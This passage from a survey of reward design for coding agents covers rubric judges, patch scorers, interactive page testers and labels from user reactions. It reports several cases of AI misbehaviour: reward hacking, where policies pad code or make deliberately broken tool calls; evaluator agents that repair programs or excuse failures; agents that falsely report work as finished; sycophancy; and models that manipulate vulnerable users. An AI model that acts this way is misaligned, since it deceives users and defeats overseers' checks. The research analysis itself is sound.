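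That reading of 54% is generous. The auditor was GPT-5, which had also marked the patches, so it was partly reviewing its own verdicts. It had access to the human patch and the hidden tests, but no person checked the results. It also counted objections to stray debugging code and unrelated edits as substantive, and these can be fair even when the patch works.

Checklists also keep some of the bias of text similarity. Across the 7,160 patches in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics*, failing patches averaged 0.51, correct patches written differently from the human one averaged 0.78, and correct patches that resembled it averaged 0.87. The gap between the two correct groups was largest on the scope criteria, some of which described where and how the human had made the change. Correctness affected the score much more than resemblance did, but a policy trained on these scores would still get some reward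 for imitating the reference.

### SWE-RM: learning to predict the test result

Instead of writing out criteria, a developer can train a model to predict whether a patch will pass. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 100,000 rollouts, each labelled by running tests. The scorer reads the whole rollout and the final patch, and then answers whether the agent solved the problem. The score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers:

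score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The method needs tests only to label the training data, and the trained scorer can then grade patches in projects that have none. Errors in the tests can carry over to the scorer, although Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no rollout had solved, which often had unfair tests or unclear requests. The whole rollout gives the scorer more evidence than the patch alone, but it also includes the agent's claims about its own work, which Raghavendra and colleagues hid from their judge.

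Using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Reading long inputs was important, because a scorer limited to 32,000 tokens could grade only 12.5% of the rollouts.

### Two scorers that choose equally well

Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers before building the final model. Scorer A improved the results by 4.7 points when used to choose patches, and scorer B improved them by 4.5. When the scorers were used as training rewards, A produced steady improvement, but B's run became unstable and collapsed.

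Choosing a patch depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses every score. Suppose two scorers grade four attempts, of which the first two are correct. The last two columns of the table below give the attempts' advantages under group-relative training.

| Attempt | Correct? | Good scorer | Bad scorer | Advantage, good scorer | Advantage, bad scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.15 | +0.93 |
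| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.82 | −1.67 |
| 3 | no | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.82 | +0.56 |
| 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.7 | −1.15 | +0.19 |

Both scorers pick attempt 1. But training on the bad scorer's grades would strongly discourage a correct repair and reinforce both failures.

ROC-AUC captures this difference because it compares every passing rollout with every failing one. It was 0.764 for scorer A and 0.669 for scorer B. Shum and colleagues also emphasise calibration, which means that about 90% of the rollouts scored around 0.9 should pass. They sorted the scores into ten bands and measured the average gap between a band's scores and its success rate. The gap was 0.077 for A and 0.210 for B.

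The case for requiring a scorer to rank attempts correctly is stronger than the case for requiring calibrated scores. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Before the Rollout Ends* that overconfidence does no harm in group-relative training if it is the same for every attempt at a task. Calibration errors that change the score gaps between attempts can still affect training.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because B was worse on both measures. The scorers' training data also differed: A's rollouts came from several models and contained two successes for every failure, while B's came only from Claude and contained one success for every four failures. B may have been bad at judging the Qwen policy's work.

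In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) offer some support for treating the two uses separately. They trained models to judge contest programs, then measured how well each model picked the best program and how well it ranked them all. Learning from wrong verdicts as well as right ones improved picking by about the same amount at every model size, but improved ranking more in larger models. They also warn that training a policy is a noisy way to test a reward, because some models improve even when the rewards are random.

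### Adding the score to the test result

In SWE-RM's main reinforcement-learning experiment, the reward combined the tests with the scorer:

- 1 + score if the patch passes;
- score if it fails;
- −0.5 + score if the agent doesn't finish.

A passing patch therefore earns between 1 and 2, and a failing one between 0 and 1. The scorer can rank patches with the same test result, but it can't rank a failing patch above a passing one. Since failing patches can get different scores, the policy can learn even when every attempt fails.

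After about 100 training steps, the policy trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. The policy trained on the scorer alone improved faster at first but levelled off below the combined-reward policy. The table gives results on four other benchmarks. The "weak scorer" was about as good as SWE-RM at choosing patches, according to Shum and colleagues, but had a lower ROC-AUC and worse calibration.

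| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Weak scorer only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On these benchmarks, the scorer alone was about as good a reward as the tests. This is the best evidence that a developer could train an agent on projects without tests, at least for a short run and with a scorer that has already learned from many tested projects. The combined reward did best and solves the problem of coarse results, but it needs tests for every task, so developers would still have to set up each code base.

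Other methods also use a model's judgement to refine a test result. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the policy compares the debugging in pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result. The comparisons add a limited amount to the reward, so every passing attempt still scores higher than every failing one. The limit also restricts the damage if the policy starts scoring its own attempts too generously. This method improved both of the Qwen models trained with it, without a separate scorer. *BoostAPR* (2026) trains one scorer for whole patches and another that assigns credit to individual lines. The patch scorer's targets include the share of tests passed and a penalty for large edits, so it learns to give partial credit.

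### Choosing a patch and training on its score

Most of the evidence for checklists and scorers comes from choosing among finished patches, where a scorer's weaknesses can do only limited harm. Suppose one patch in 10,000 contains a trick that earns a top score for bad code. Choosing the top-scored of 16 patches would select such a patch at most 16 times in 10,000. During training, the rate can rise above that limit because rewarding the trick makes it more common, as happened with the planted trigger words.

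Even when a scorer is used only to choose among patches, not to train the agent, more candidates mean more chances for scoring errors. Shum and colleagues found that scorers trained on fewer than about 5,000 rollouts could choose worse patches as the number of candidates grew, because one undeserved high score is enough to select a bad patch.

Yao and colleagues retested both methods on newer models, with eight attempts per bug. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved.

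| How the patch was chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| SWE-RM | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| Perfect choice | 76.2 | 78.6 |

The gains over random choice were much smaller than in the original studies. Agentic Rubrics gave two or more attempts the same top score on 57.2% of the bugs for Nemotron and 88.8% for Qwen. The models wrote their own checklists in this retest, which may explain part of the drop, since checklists written by weaker models had also done worse in the original study. SWE-RM had learned mainly from older Qwen models, and Yao and colleagues were also promoting their own method. Still, the ties could be a problem in training, because a checklist can't distinguish between the best attempts if they all meet every criterion, just as a pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish between attempts that pass.

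Raghavendra and colleagues did not train a policy on their checklist scores, and they leave the problem of reward hacking to later work. Experiments with other tasks suggest what could go wrong. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents in simulated environments that change as they work, used the benchmark's verifier as a training reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code in its outputs, which overwhelmed the judge model and led it to accept failures. Adding a style check stopped this. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), software could compute exactly whether each reason a model cited was relevant. Training on a lenient verifier led to less true reward than training on the exact one in every replication run, and the difference was significant in most runs.

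A policy trained on patch scores might learn something similar, such as adding comments that tell the judge every case works. The SWE-RM runs showed no obvious sign of this, and their gains are real in the sense that the final scores came from tests. But 100 steps is short compared with the runs in which policies learned to exploit checklist judges. It is also unclear why the run that used only the scorer levelled off. Shum and colleagues suspect inaccurate scores. The training tasks had tests, so the researchers could check whether the scorer became less accurate during training by comparing its verdicts with the test results at each stage.

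Yao and colleagues trained a 9B Qwen model on checklist scores. They stopped each rollout after 40 steps, often before the agent had finished, and had a judge model grade the work so far. The trained model solved 51.6% of held-out problems, up from 44.5% before training. When they trained it on full rollouts with test results as the reward, it solved 49.7%. The checklist run used about half as many tokens. The stated margins of error, about one point either way, don't include variation between training runs, so the 1.9-point lead may be partly luck.

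The checklist scores worked even though they often disagreed with the tests. When one attempt passed and another failed, the passing attempt had the higher score only 60.9% of the time. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because an attempt that looks promising after 40 steps can still go wrong. The scores also provided a signal more often than the tests did. The test-based run discarded 34.3% of groups because every attempt had the same result, whereas the checklist judge was unable to separate the attempts in 9.9% of groups.

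These checklists still depended on tests, however. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote them after seeing earlier attempts at the same tasks and their test results, and the researchers tuned the weights to agree with those results. In preliminary experiments, training on checklists that a weaker model wrote without the test results did not work as well as training on tests.

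## Judging by use: web pages, whole programs and users' reactions

A judge that reads a patch can assume most of the program works, because it worked before the patch. When an agent writes a web page or a whole program from a description, all the code is new, and a fault may stay hidden until someone clicks a button or runs a command. *The Verification Horizon*, which the Qwen team published in June 2026, describes experiments that base the reward on using the product. The verdicts come from a model that operates web pages, an agent that tests whole programs, and the recorded reactions of the people who asked for the work.

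### Ranking models and comparing pages

The team's simpler judge for web pages works from the request, the source code and several screenshots, without operating the page itself. One screenshot is taken after software has opened the menus and hidden panels. The judge gives each checklist item a score from 0 to 10. The checklists average 26 items per request. About 38% of the items concern what the page does, 19% its content, and the rest its appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

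The team compared this judge's verdicts with people's on pages that eight models made for 671 requests. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and the people put the eight models in the same order. The next column converts a second rank correlation, Kendall's τ, into a number of pairs of models. The last column covers 15,698 comparisons of two pages made for the same request.

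| Judge model | Instructions | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the same order | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | default | 0.81 | 24 of 28 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | strict | 0.81 | 24 of 28 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | default | 0.91 | 25 of 28 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | strict | 0.91 | 25 of 28 | 36.1% |

Ties probably explain why the judge agreed with people only 40% of the time. The paper doesn't define agreement or say how it treats ties, but if "A is better", "B is better" and "equal" are three separate verdicts, chance agreement is closer to a third. If every comparison had a winner, chance agreement would be 50%, and a judge at 40% would tend to rank the models backwards.

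Suppose people prefer model A's page on 50 of 100 requests, prefer B's on 30 and call 20 equal. The judge prefers A on 45, prefers B on 35 and calls 20 equal, but its verdict on any one request is unrelated to what people thought of those two pages. They will agree on about 37% of the requests:

0.50 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.37

Both still rank A above B. Over hundreds of requests, a judge that leans only slightly towards the better model can rank models correctly, even if it can't tell which of two particular pages is better. The Qwen judge may do better than this imaginary one, but the published figures don't show that it does. Which judge is better also depends on the measure, since Qwen3.6-Max was better at ranking the models and worse at single comparisons.

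Training depends on individual comparisons, because group-relative methods compare pages made for the same request. The automatically generated nuggets at TREC 2024 had the same weakness, since they ranked whole systems well but ranked answers to a single question poorly. The web page judge also made a systematic error that policies learned to exploit.

### Longer code and a judge that clicks

The Qwen team trained policies against two static judges, called visual and hybrid, and against an interactive judge that operates the page. The policies trained with the static judges learned to write more and more CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour. The extra code raised their scores from those judges, but the policy trained with the interactive judge did better on test requests while keeping its output about the same length.

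The static judge's instructions suggest how longer code could score higher. They state that the judge can verify dynamic behaviour only from the code, so if the checklist asks for a form that rejects invalid email addresses, the judge has to decide whether it would by reading the code. The judge can give credit for each extra function, even if nothing on the page calls it. The instructions also say that a feature that exists but doesn't work is not a pass, but a judge that never uses the feature will often miss the fault.

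The interactive judge works in four steps:

1. Software extracts the page's structure, including its buttons, fields and the keys it responds to, and a list of critical and detailed criteria is drawn up for the request.
2. A planning model writes the complete list of actions in one go, choosing from operations such as clicking, scrolling, hovering and filling in a form.
3. A browser carries out the actions and records the screen, the changes to the page and any error messages.
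4. A judge model scores selected frames of the recording, together with the source code, against the criteria.

For an online shop, the plan might put two items in the basket, remove one and check the total. A page may contain a function that adds up prices correctly but is not connected to the basket. The static judge could give the page full marks, but in the recording the total would stay at zero.

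Planning everything in advance reduces the number of model calls and prevents one bad decision from leading to another, but the plan can't be changed if something unexpected appears on the page. If a cookie notice covers the basket, the remaining clicks may miss and a working page may lose marks. Something similar probably happened in the team's own tests. When the planner was also given the checklist, the average ratings of two models rose by about 15 points on a chess-style Elo scale, presumably because the clicks reached features that the earlier plans had missed.

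Other groups let the judge choose its actions as it goes. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one agent operates the page while a second model scores each change in parallel, so the agent doesn't have to wait for verdicts. A third model combines the verdicts into a score out of 100, which the system then adjusts for visual flaws. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) rewards each step of building a website with the sum of a screenshot score and a score from an agent that tries out the site. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) also uses an agent that operates pages, but warns that irrelevant text can mislead such agents. Since the policy writes the page, it could learn to put misleading text there.

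For their main result, the Qwen team used the interactive judge to select training examples by rejection sampling. A model made four pages for each request, the judge picked the best, and the model then learned to imitate the chosen pages. The model's score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its Elo rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. A 36-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons.

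The human evaluation is better evidence than the automated benchmark. The benchmark rating may come from the same interactive judge that selected the training pages, since the team's reliability tests apply that judge to the benchmark. Ratings of a single model also varied by up to 30 points between repeated runs. Even the human result doesn't isolate the judge's contribution, because the team did not train a model on pages picked at random from each set of four.

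The team attributes the stable code length to a reward based on the page's behaviour rather than its source. But the interactive judge still reads the source, so it could reward code that the plan never exercised. The training curves suggest this was not a serious problem in the run shown.

### An agent that tests whole programs

A description of a whole program usually states what the program should do but leaves the design open. A full set of tests could run to hundreds, and different designs can fail in different ways. The Qwen team therefore used an evaluating agent, which turns the description into a checklist and examines the program against each item. The agent reports the share of items passed and an overall score that accounts for some items mattering more than others.

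The team measured the evaluator's accuracy on 104 tasks for which a real project's tests were available. For each task, they kept up to four programs, written by various models, whose test results differed widely. A good evaluator should give the highest overall score to the program that passes the most tests.

The first instructions described a sensible review, but the evaluator often just read the code and approved whatever looked plausible. When the team told it to run tests, it mostly tested single functions and could give a good score to a program that failed to start. Sometimes it repaired the program before grading it, and so graded its own work, or ran the tests written by the program's author. When its own tests failed, it sometimes argued that the program's behaviour was acceptable anyway.

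The team rewrote the instructions after each discovery. In the table, τ measures how well the evaluator ranked all the programs for a task. The average loss is the difference in test score between the best program and the one the evaluator chose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Main addition to the instructions | Best program chosen | τ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write and run tests | 57.9% | 0.379 | 0.086 |
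| 2 | Test the program from start to finish | 63.9% | 0.420 | 0.088 |
| 3 | Don't repair the program, reuse its tests or excuse failures | 62.4% | 0.440 | 0.081 |
| 4 | Read only the code that matters | 67.4% | 0.473 | 0.089 |
| 5 | Detailed procedures and lists of forbidden commands | 59.6% | 0.471 | 0.098 |

The team concludes that moderately detailed rules help and that too many overwhelm the model. The overall improvement in ranking from version 1 to version 4 looks real, but the drop at version 5 is weaker evidence, because it amounts to about eight tasks and τ hardly changed. In a later comparison, what appears to be the same model with the version 4 instructions chose the best program only 62.6% of the time, so repeating a measurement can change the result about as much as changing the rules does.

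The average loss did not improve either. Version 4 chose wrongly less often than version 1, but its mistakes must have been worse on average. Dividing the average loss by the share of wrong choices gives a loss of about 0.20 per mistake for version 1 and 0.27 for version 4.

A stronger model made a better evaluator. With the version 4 instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the best program 70.4% of the time, with a τ of 0.579. But the best evaluator for ranking programs isn't always the best for filtering them. Qwen 3.7 Plus was much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at choosing the best program (67.3% against 54.5%). When each evaluator kept only the programs it scored 8 or higher, the passing mark in the instructions, DeepSeek's selection had a slightly higher average test score (0.611 against 0.595), though neither average is high for programs an evaluator had approved.

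Reinforcement learning needs good rankings, while choosing examples for imitation mainly requires keeping bad programs out. Rejecting some good programs does little harm if there are plenty. The team tested only the selection of examples for imitation. An in-house model wrote 19,050 programs from descriptions and then evaluated them. A smaller Qwen model, which scored 11.4 before training, learned to imitate the selected programs. The table gives its score at different stages.

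| Training data | Examples | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 20.3 | 21.2 | 21.6 | – |
| Evaluator's selection | 9,139 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 23.5 | – |
| Everything | 19,050 | 20.8 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 24.8 |

(The two smaller sets ran out at step 426, so their last scores come from there.)

Most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model's programs, regardless of how they were selected. Training on the evaluator's selection scored 1.9 points higher than training on a random selection of the same size. That difference could be mostly chance, even though each score is an average of three evaluations, because the run on all the data fell by 2 points and then rose by 3.6 between successive measurements. Training on all the data gave the highest score, so on this evidence the evaluator saves training time more than it improves the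 final model.

### Turning replies into labels

An engineer who tells a coding agent "no, revert it" is judging the agent's last piece of work. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions between its company's senior software engineers and a coding agent. Half of the sessions ended within three rounds, where a round is one message from the user and the agent's whole response to it.

A judge model, Qwen-Plus, read the sessions and labelled each reply after the opening request as positive, negative or neutral towards the agent's previous response. It had to quote the words that justified each label. If a reply was ambiguous the label was neutral, and if it mixed praise and complaint the label was negative. Some of the rules are subtle:

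| User's reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This time it works", then a new request | positive | Accepts the result |
| "Okay", then an unrelated task | neutral | "Okay" only moves the work along |
| An error message from running the agent's code | negative | The code failed |
| An error message that the agent had asked for | neutral | The user is supplying information |
| "Did you forget to add the index?" | negative | The user already knows the answer |

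The judge separately recorded whether the user was being fair. If a user blames the agent because another program has locked a file, the reaction is labeled negative but unfair. In one example from the judge's instructions, the agent has written a function that calls itself and never stops. The user glances at its first line and replies, "Looks fine, let's continue to the next step." This reaction is labeled positive but unreasonable, and the instructions say not to use such replies as good examples.

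Of the labelled replies, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People rarely praise an agent for doing what they asked and instead just make the next request. Negative reactions were clearer, as the judge was highly confident about 82% of them but only 19% of the neutral ones. Among the complaints, 57% were about work that didn't function and 21% were about misunderstood requests.

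The labels may be less reliable than they look. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to find complaints and corrections in 20,574 public coding sessions. A second pass by the same model kept only 53.9% of the episodes found in the first. One common error was reporting a problem based on the model's own assessment of the agent's behaviour when the developer had not objected. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

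The Qwen judge's instructions warn against this error. As evidence of quality, the team reports that negative reactions were much more common in failed sessions (61% of rounds) than in successful ones (8%), and that 99% of users' evaluations were reasonable. But the same judge produced all of these labels, so they could be consistent and still be wrong.

### Moving away from rejected work

The simplest way to use the sessions is to train the model to imitate everything the agent did, ignoring the reactions. A model trained this way averaged 41.8% on three sets of bug repairs from SWE-bench. Giving rejected responses 80% of the normal weight raised the average to 44.4%, but giving them half weight lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving them out lowered it to 37.2%. The team's explanation is that rejected responses still contain a lot of useful work.

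Less weight only makes the model imitate a response less. To push it away from rejected work, the team adapted KTO, a method named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each example, whereas many preference methods need a better and a worse answer to the same request. The Qwen version, Span-KTO, applies a label to everything the agent did in response to one message. For each such stretch, it adds up how far the probability of the text has moved from the starting model's:

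r = sum over the stretch of ln( π(token) / π₀(token) )

A token is a word or part of a word. The method also keeps a running average z of r over all labelled stretches. The losses are

rejected stretch: −σ( −β(r − z) )

accepted stretch: −σ( β(r − z) )

where σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Training lowers the loss, so it makes rejected stretches less probable relative to the average and accepted ones more probable. Neutral stretches are simply imitated.

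Suppose a rejected stretch has 1,000 tokens, z is 0 and β is 0.01, the value the team chose. At the start, r is 0 and the loss is −0.5. If each token becomes about 10% less probable, r is about −100 and the loss falls to −0.73. By the time r reaches −500, the loss changes with r at less than 3% of its initial rate, so the method largely stops lowering the probability of text that training has already made much less likely. If training made every labelled stretch less probable by the same amount, z would fall along with r and the loss would not improve.

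The table compares the results of ordinary imitation and Span-KTO, in percent. Aone-bench is an internal set of software tasks, and OctoBench tests whether an agent follows instructions from the software around it.

| Benchmark | Imitation | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2 | 59.8 |
| Aone-bench | 14.8 | 28.1 |
| OctoBench | 62.3 | 67.4 |

Span-KTO also came first on the two other SWE-bench sets. On OctoBench, simple reweighting did nearly as well, at 67.0%. The gain on Aone-bench is large, perhaps because the company's internal tasks resemble the sessions in the training data. On tasks the agents failed to solve, a judge model rated the Span-KTO agent as more efficient and better at communicating.

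These gains are good evidence that the reactions contain useful information, because both methods used the same sessions and these benchmarks don't consist of user reactions. The size of the gains is less certain, because the team chose β and the best stage of training using SWE-bench scores. Doubling β to 0.02 lowered the three-set average from 47.8% to 43.8%, slightly below the best reweighting result. The team's explanation for the reweighting results is that leaving out rejected work hurts because the work is useful. That is hard to reconcile with the success of Span-KTO, since pushing the model away from useful work should hurt more than leaving it out.

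This is preference training on recorded sessions, so the model never makes a new attempt, sees how a user reacts and adjusts. That makes the method fairly safe, because the model has no chance to discover a phrase or habit that wins approval. The team describes users as the most faithful verifiers and as relatively robust, two of the three qualities it asks of a verifier. The method leaves the robustness claim untested, because finding out whether users' reactions stay reliable as a policy learns to win approval requires training on those reactions repeatedly.

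The team considered training a reward model on the reactions but decided against it, because a stronger policy would exploit the model's mistakes. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does train such a model, a critic that learns to predict 24 features of an agent's behaviour, along with human feedback where there is any. On SWE-bench tasks where the choice among eight attempts could affect success, choosing with the critic raised the success rate by 15.9 points over choosing at random. Like most tests of patch scorers, this one measures how well the critic chooses among finished attempts, not how well it works as a reward in training.

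### What users don't notice

Users are useful verifiers because they know what they wanted. If an agent changes the button in the list instead of the one in the pop-up, a test suite can miss the mistake, but the person who asked for the change will notice at once. Users are much less reliable at judging faults they can't see.

The never-ending function in the judge's instructions is one such fault. With the right instructions, the judge can disregard a careless "looks fine", but most unnoticed faults won't draw any comment. The user will make the next request, the judge will label the user's message neutral, and the model will learn to imitate the faulty work. More than three quarters of the reactions were neutral, so unnoticed faults labelled neutral probably matter more than mistaken praise.

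Security is a good example. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote practically all the code that the developer saved to the project. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Yet a scanning program found about 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line in the code from these sessions as in code that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times as many as in jointly written code.

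The projects and tasks differed, so the agents' independence may not have caused the whole difference. Baumann and colleagues also caution that developers may have kept more code because they checked it less. This is a problem for reward design because using the share of surviving code as a reward would make the sessions with the most security weaknesses look the most successful.

Logs also miss faults that users notice but don't mention. Tang and colleagues point out that a developer may quietly fix a small bug or discard the work, leaving no complaint in the conversation. In 22.6% of the episodes where developers did complain, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming that something was finished or working when it wasn't. The rate of problems per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports made up a growing share of the problems. These figures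 include only the false reports that developers caught. If a user believes a false report, their reaction will be neutral or positive, and training on that reaction will reinforce the false claim.

### Training on live reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on reactions from current users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on standard tests and releases the new version. Cursor had already trained its code-completion model on which suggestions users accepted, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

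In a test with randomly assigned users, the method made edits 2.3% more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied replies 3.1% less likely. The gains are modest, and neither measure would detect faults that users missed.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. One arose because Cursor discarded attempts in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. A genuine attempt is then worth −0.6 on average, while a discarded one is worth 0. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

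Composer's other trick was to ask the user to clarify a request instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so asking let it avoid a penalty. Some of these questions were probably sensible, which made the habit harder to identify as a fault. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

The Cursor team argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done, and that each hack serves as a bug report. The first claim holds only if the reward captures what users want, as the team acknowledges. In both cases it didn't, because of how Cursor converted users' reactions into numbers. The reward was encouraging the problem with the questions, which Cursor discovered by monitoring edits.

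### The pull towards pleasing

A policy can also exploit users by learning what they like to hear. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

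| Weight on Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye early, sometimes several times in a row. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful in tone. According to the paper's summary, the policy maintained helpfulness and safety while achieving the 28% gain, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

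Before this training, the reward model's average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions those versions later produced. But the researchers had not trained any of the ten to earn Love reactions. As with the web-page judge, success at comparing existing models did not show what would happen when a model was trained to raise the score.

OpenAI had a similar experience on a much larger scale. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings probably amplified the problem, although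 other changes in the update may have contributed. Together, the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The trial with users didn't reveal the problem, because the users liked the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good ratings.

Making a model more agreeable can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 when the user had stated a belief about the answer. The harm may also be limited to a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were open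 to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest, so average ratings or a small sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

Coding agents probably have less to gain from charm. An engineer who runs the program will find out whether it works, however friendly the agent was, and most of the complaints in the Qwen sessions were about code that didn't work. The incentive to charm should be stronger where the user can't easily check the work, as with security or a claim that the tests have passed. In those cases, a reward from users' reactions needs to be combined with a verifier that checks the work. Han and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the chatbot, counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is already high.
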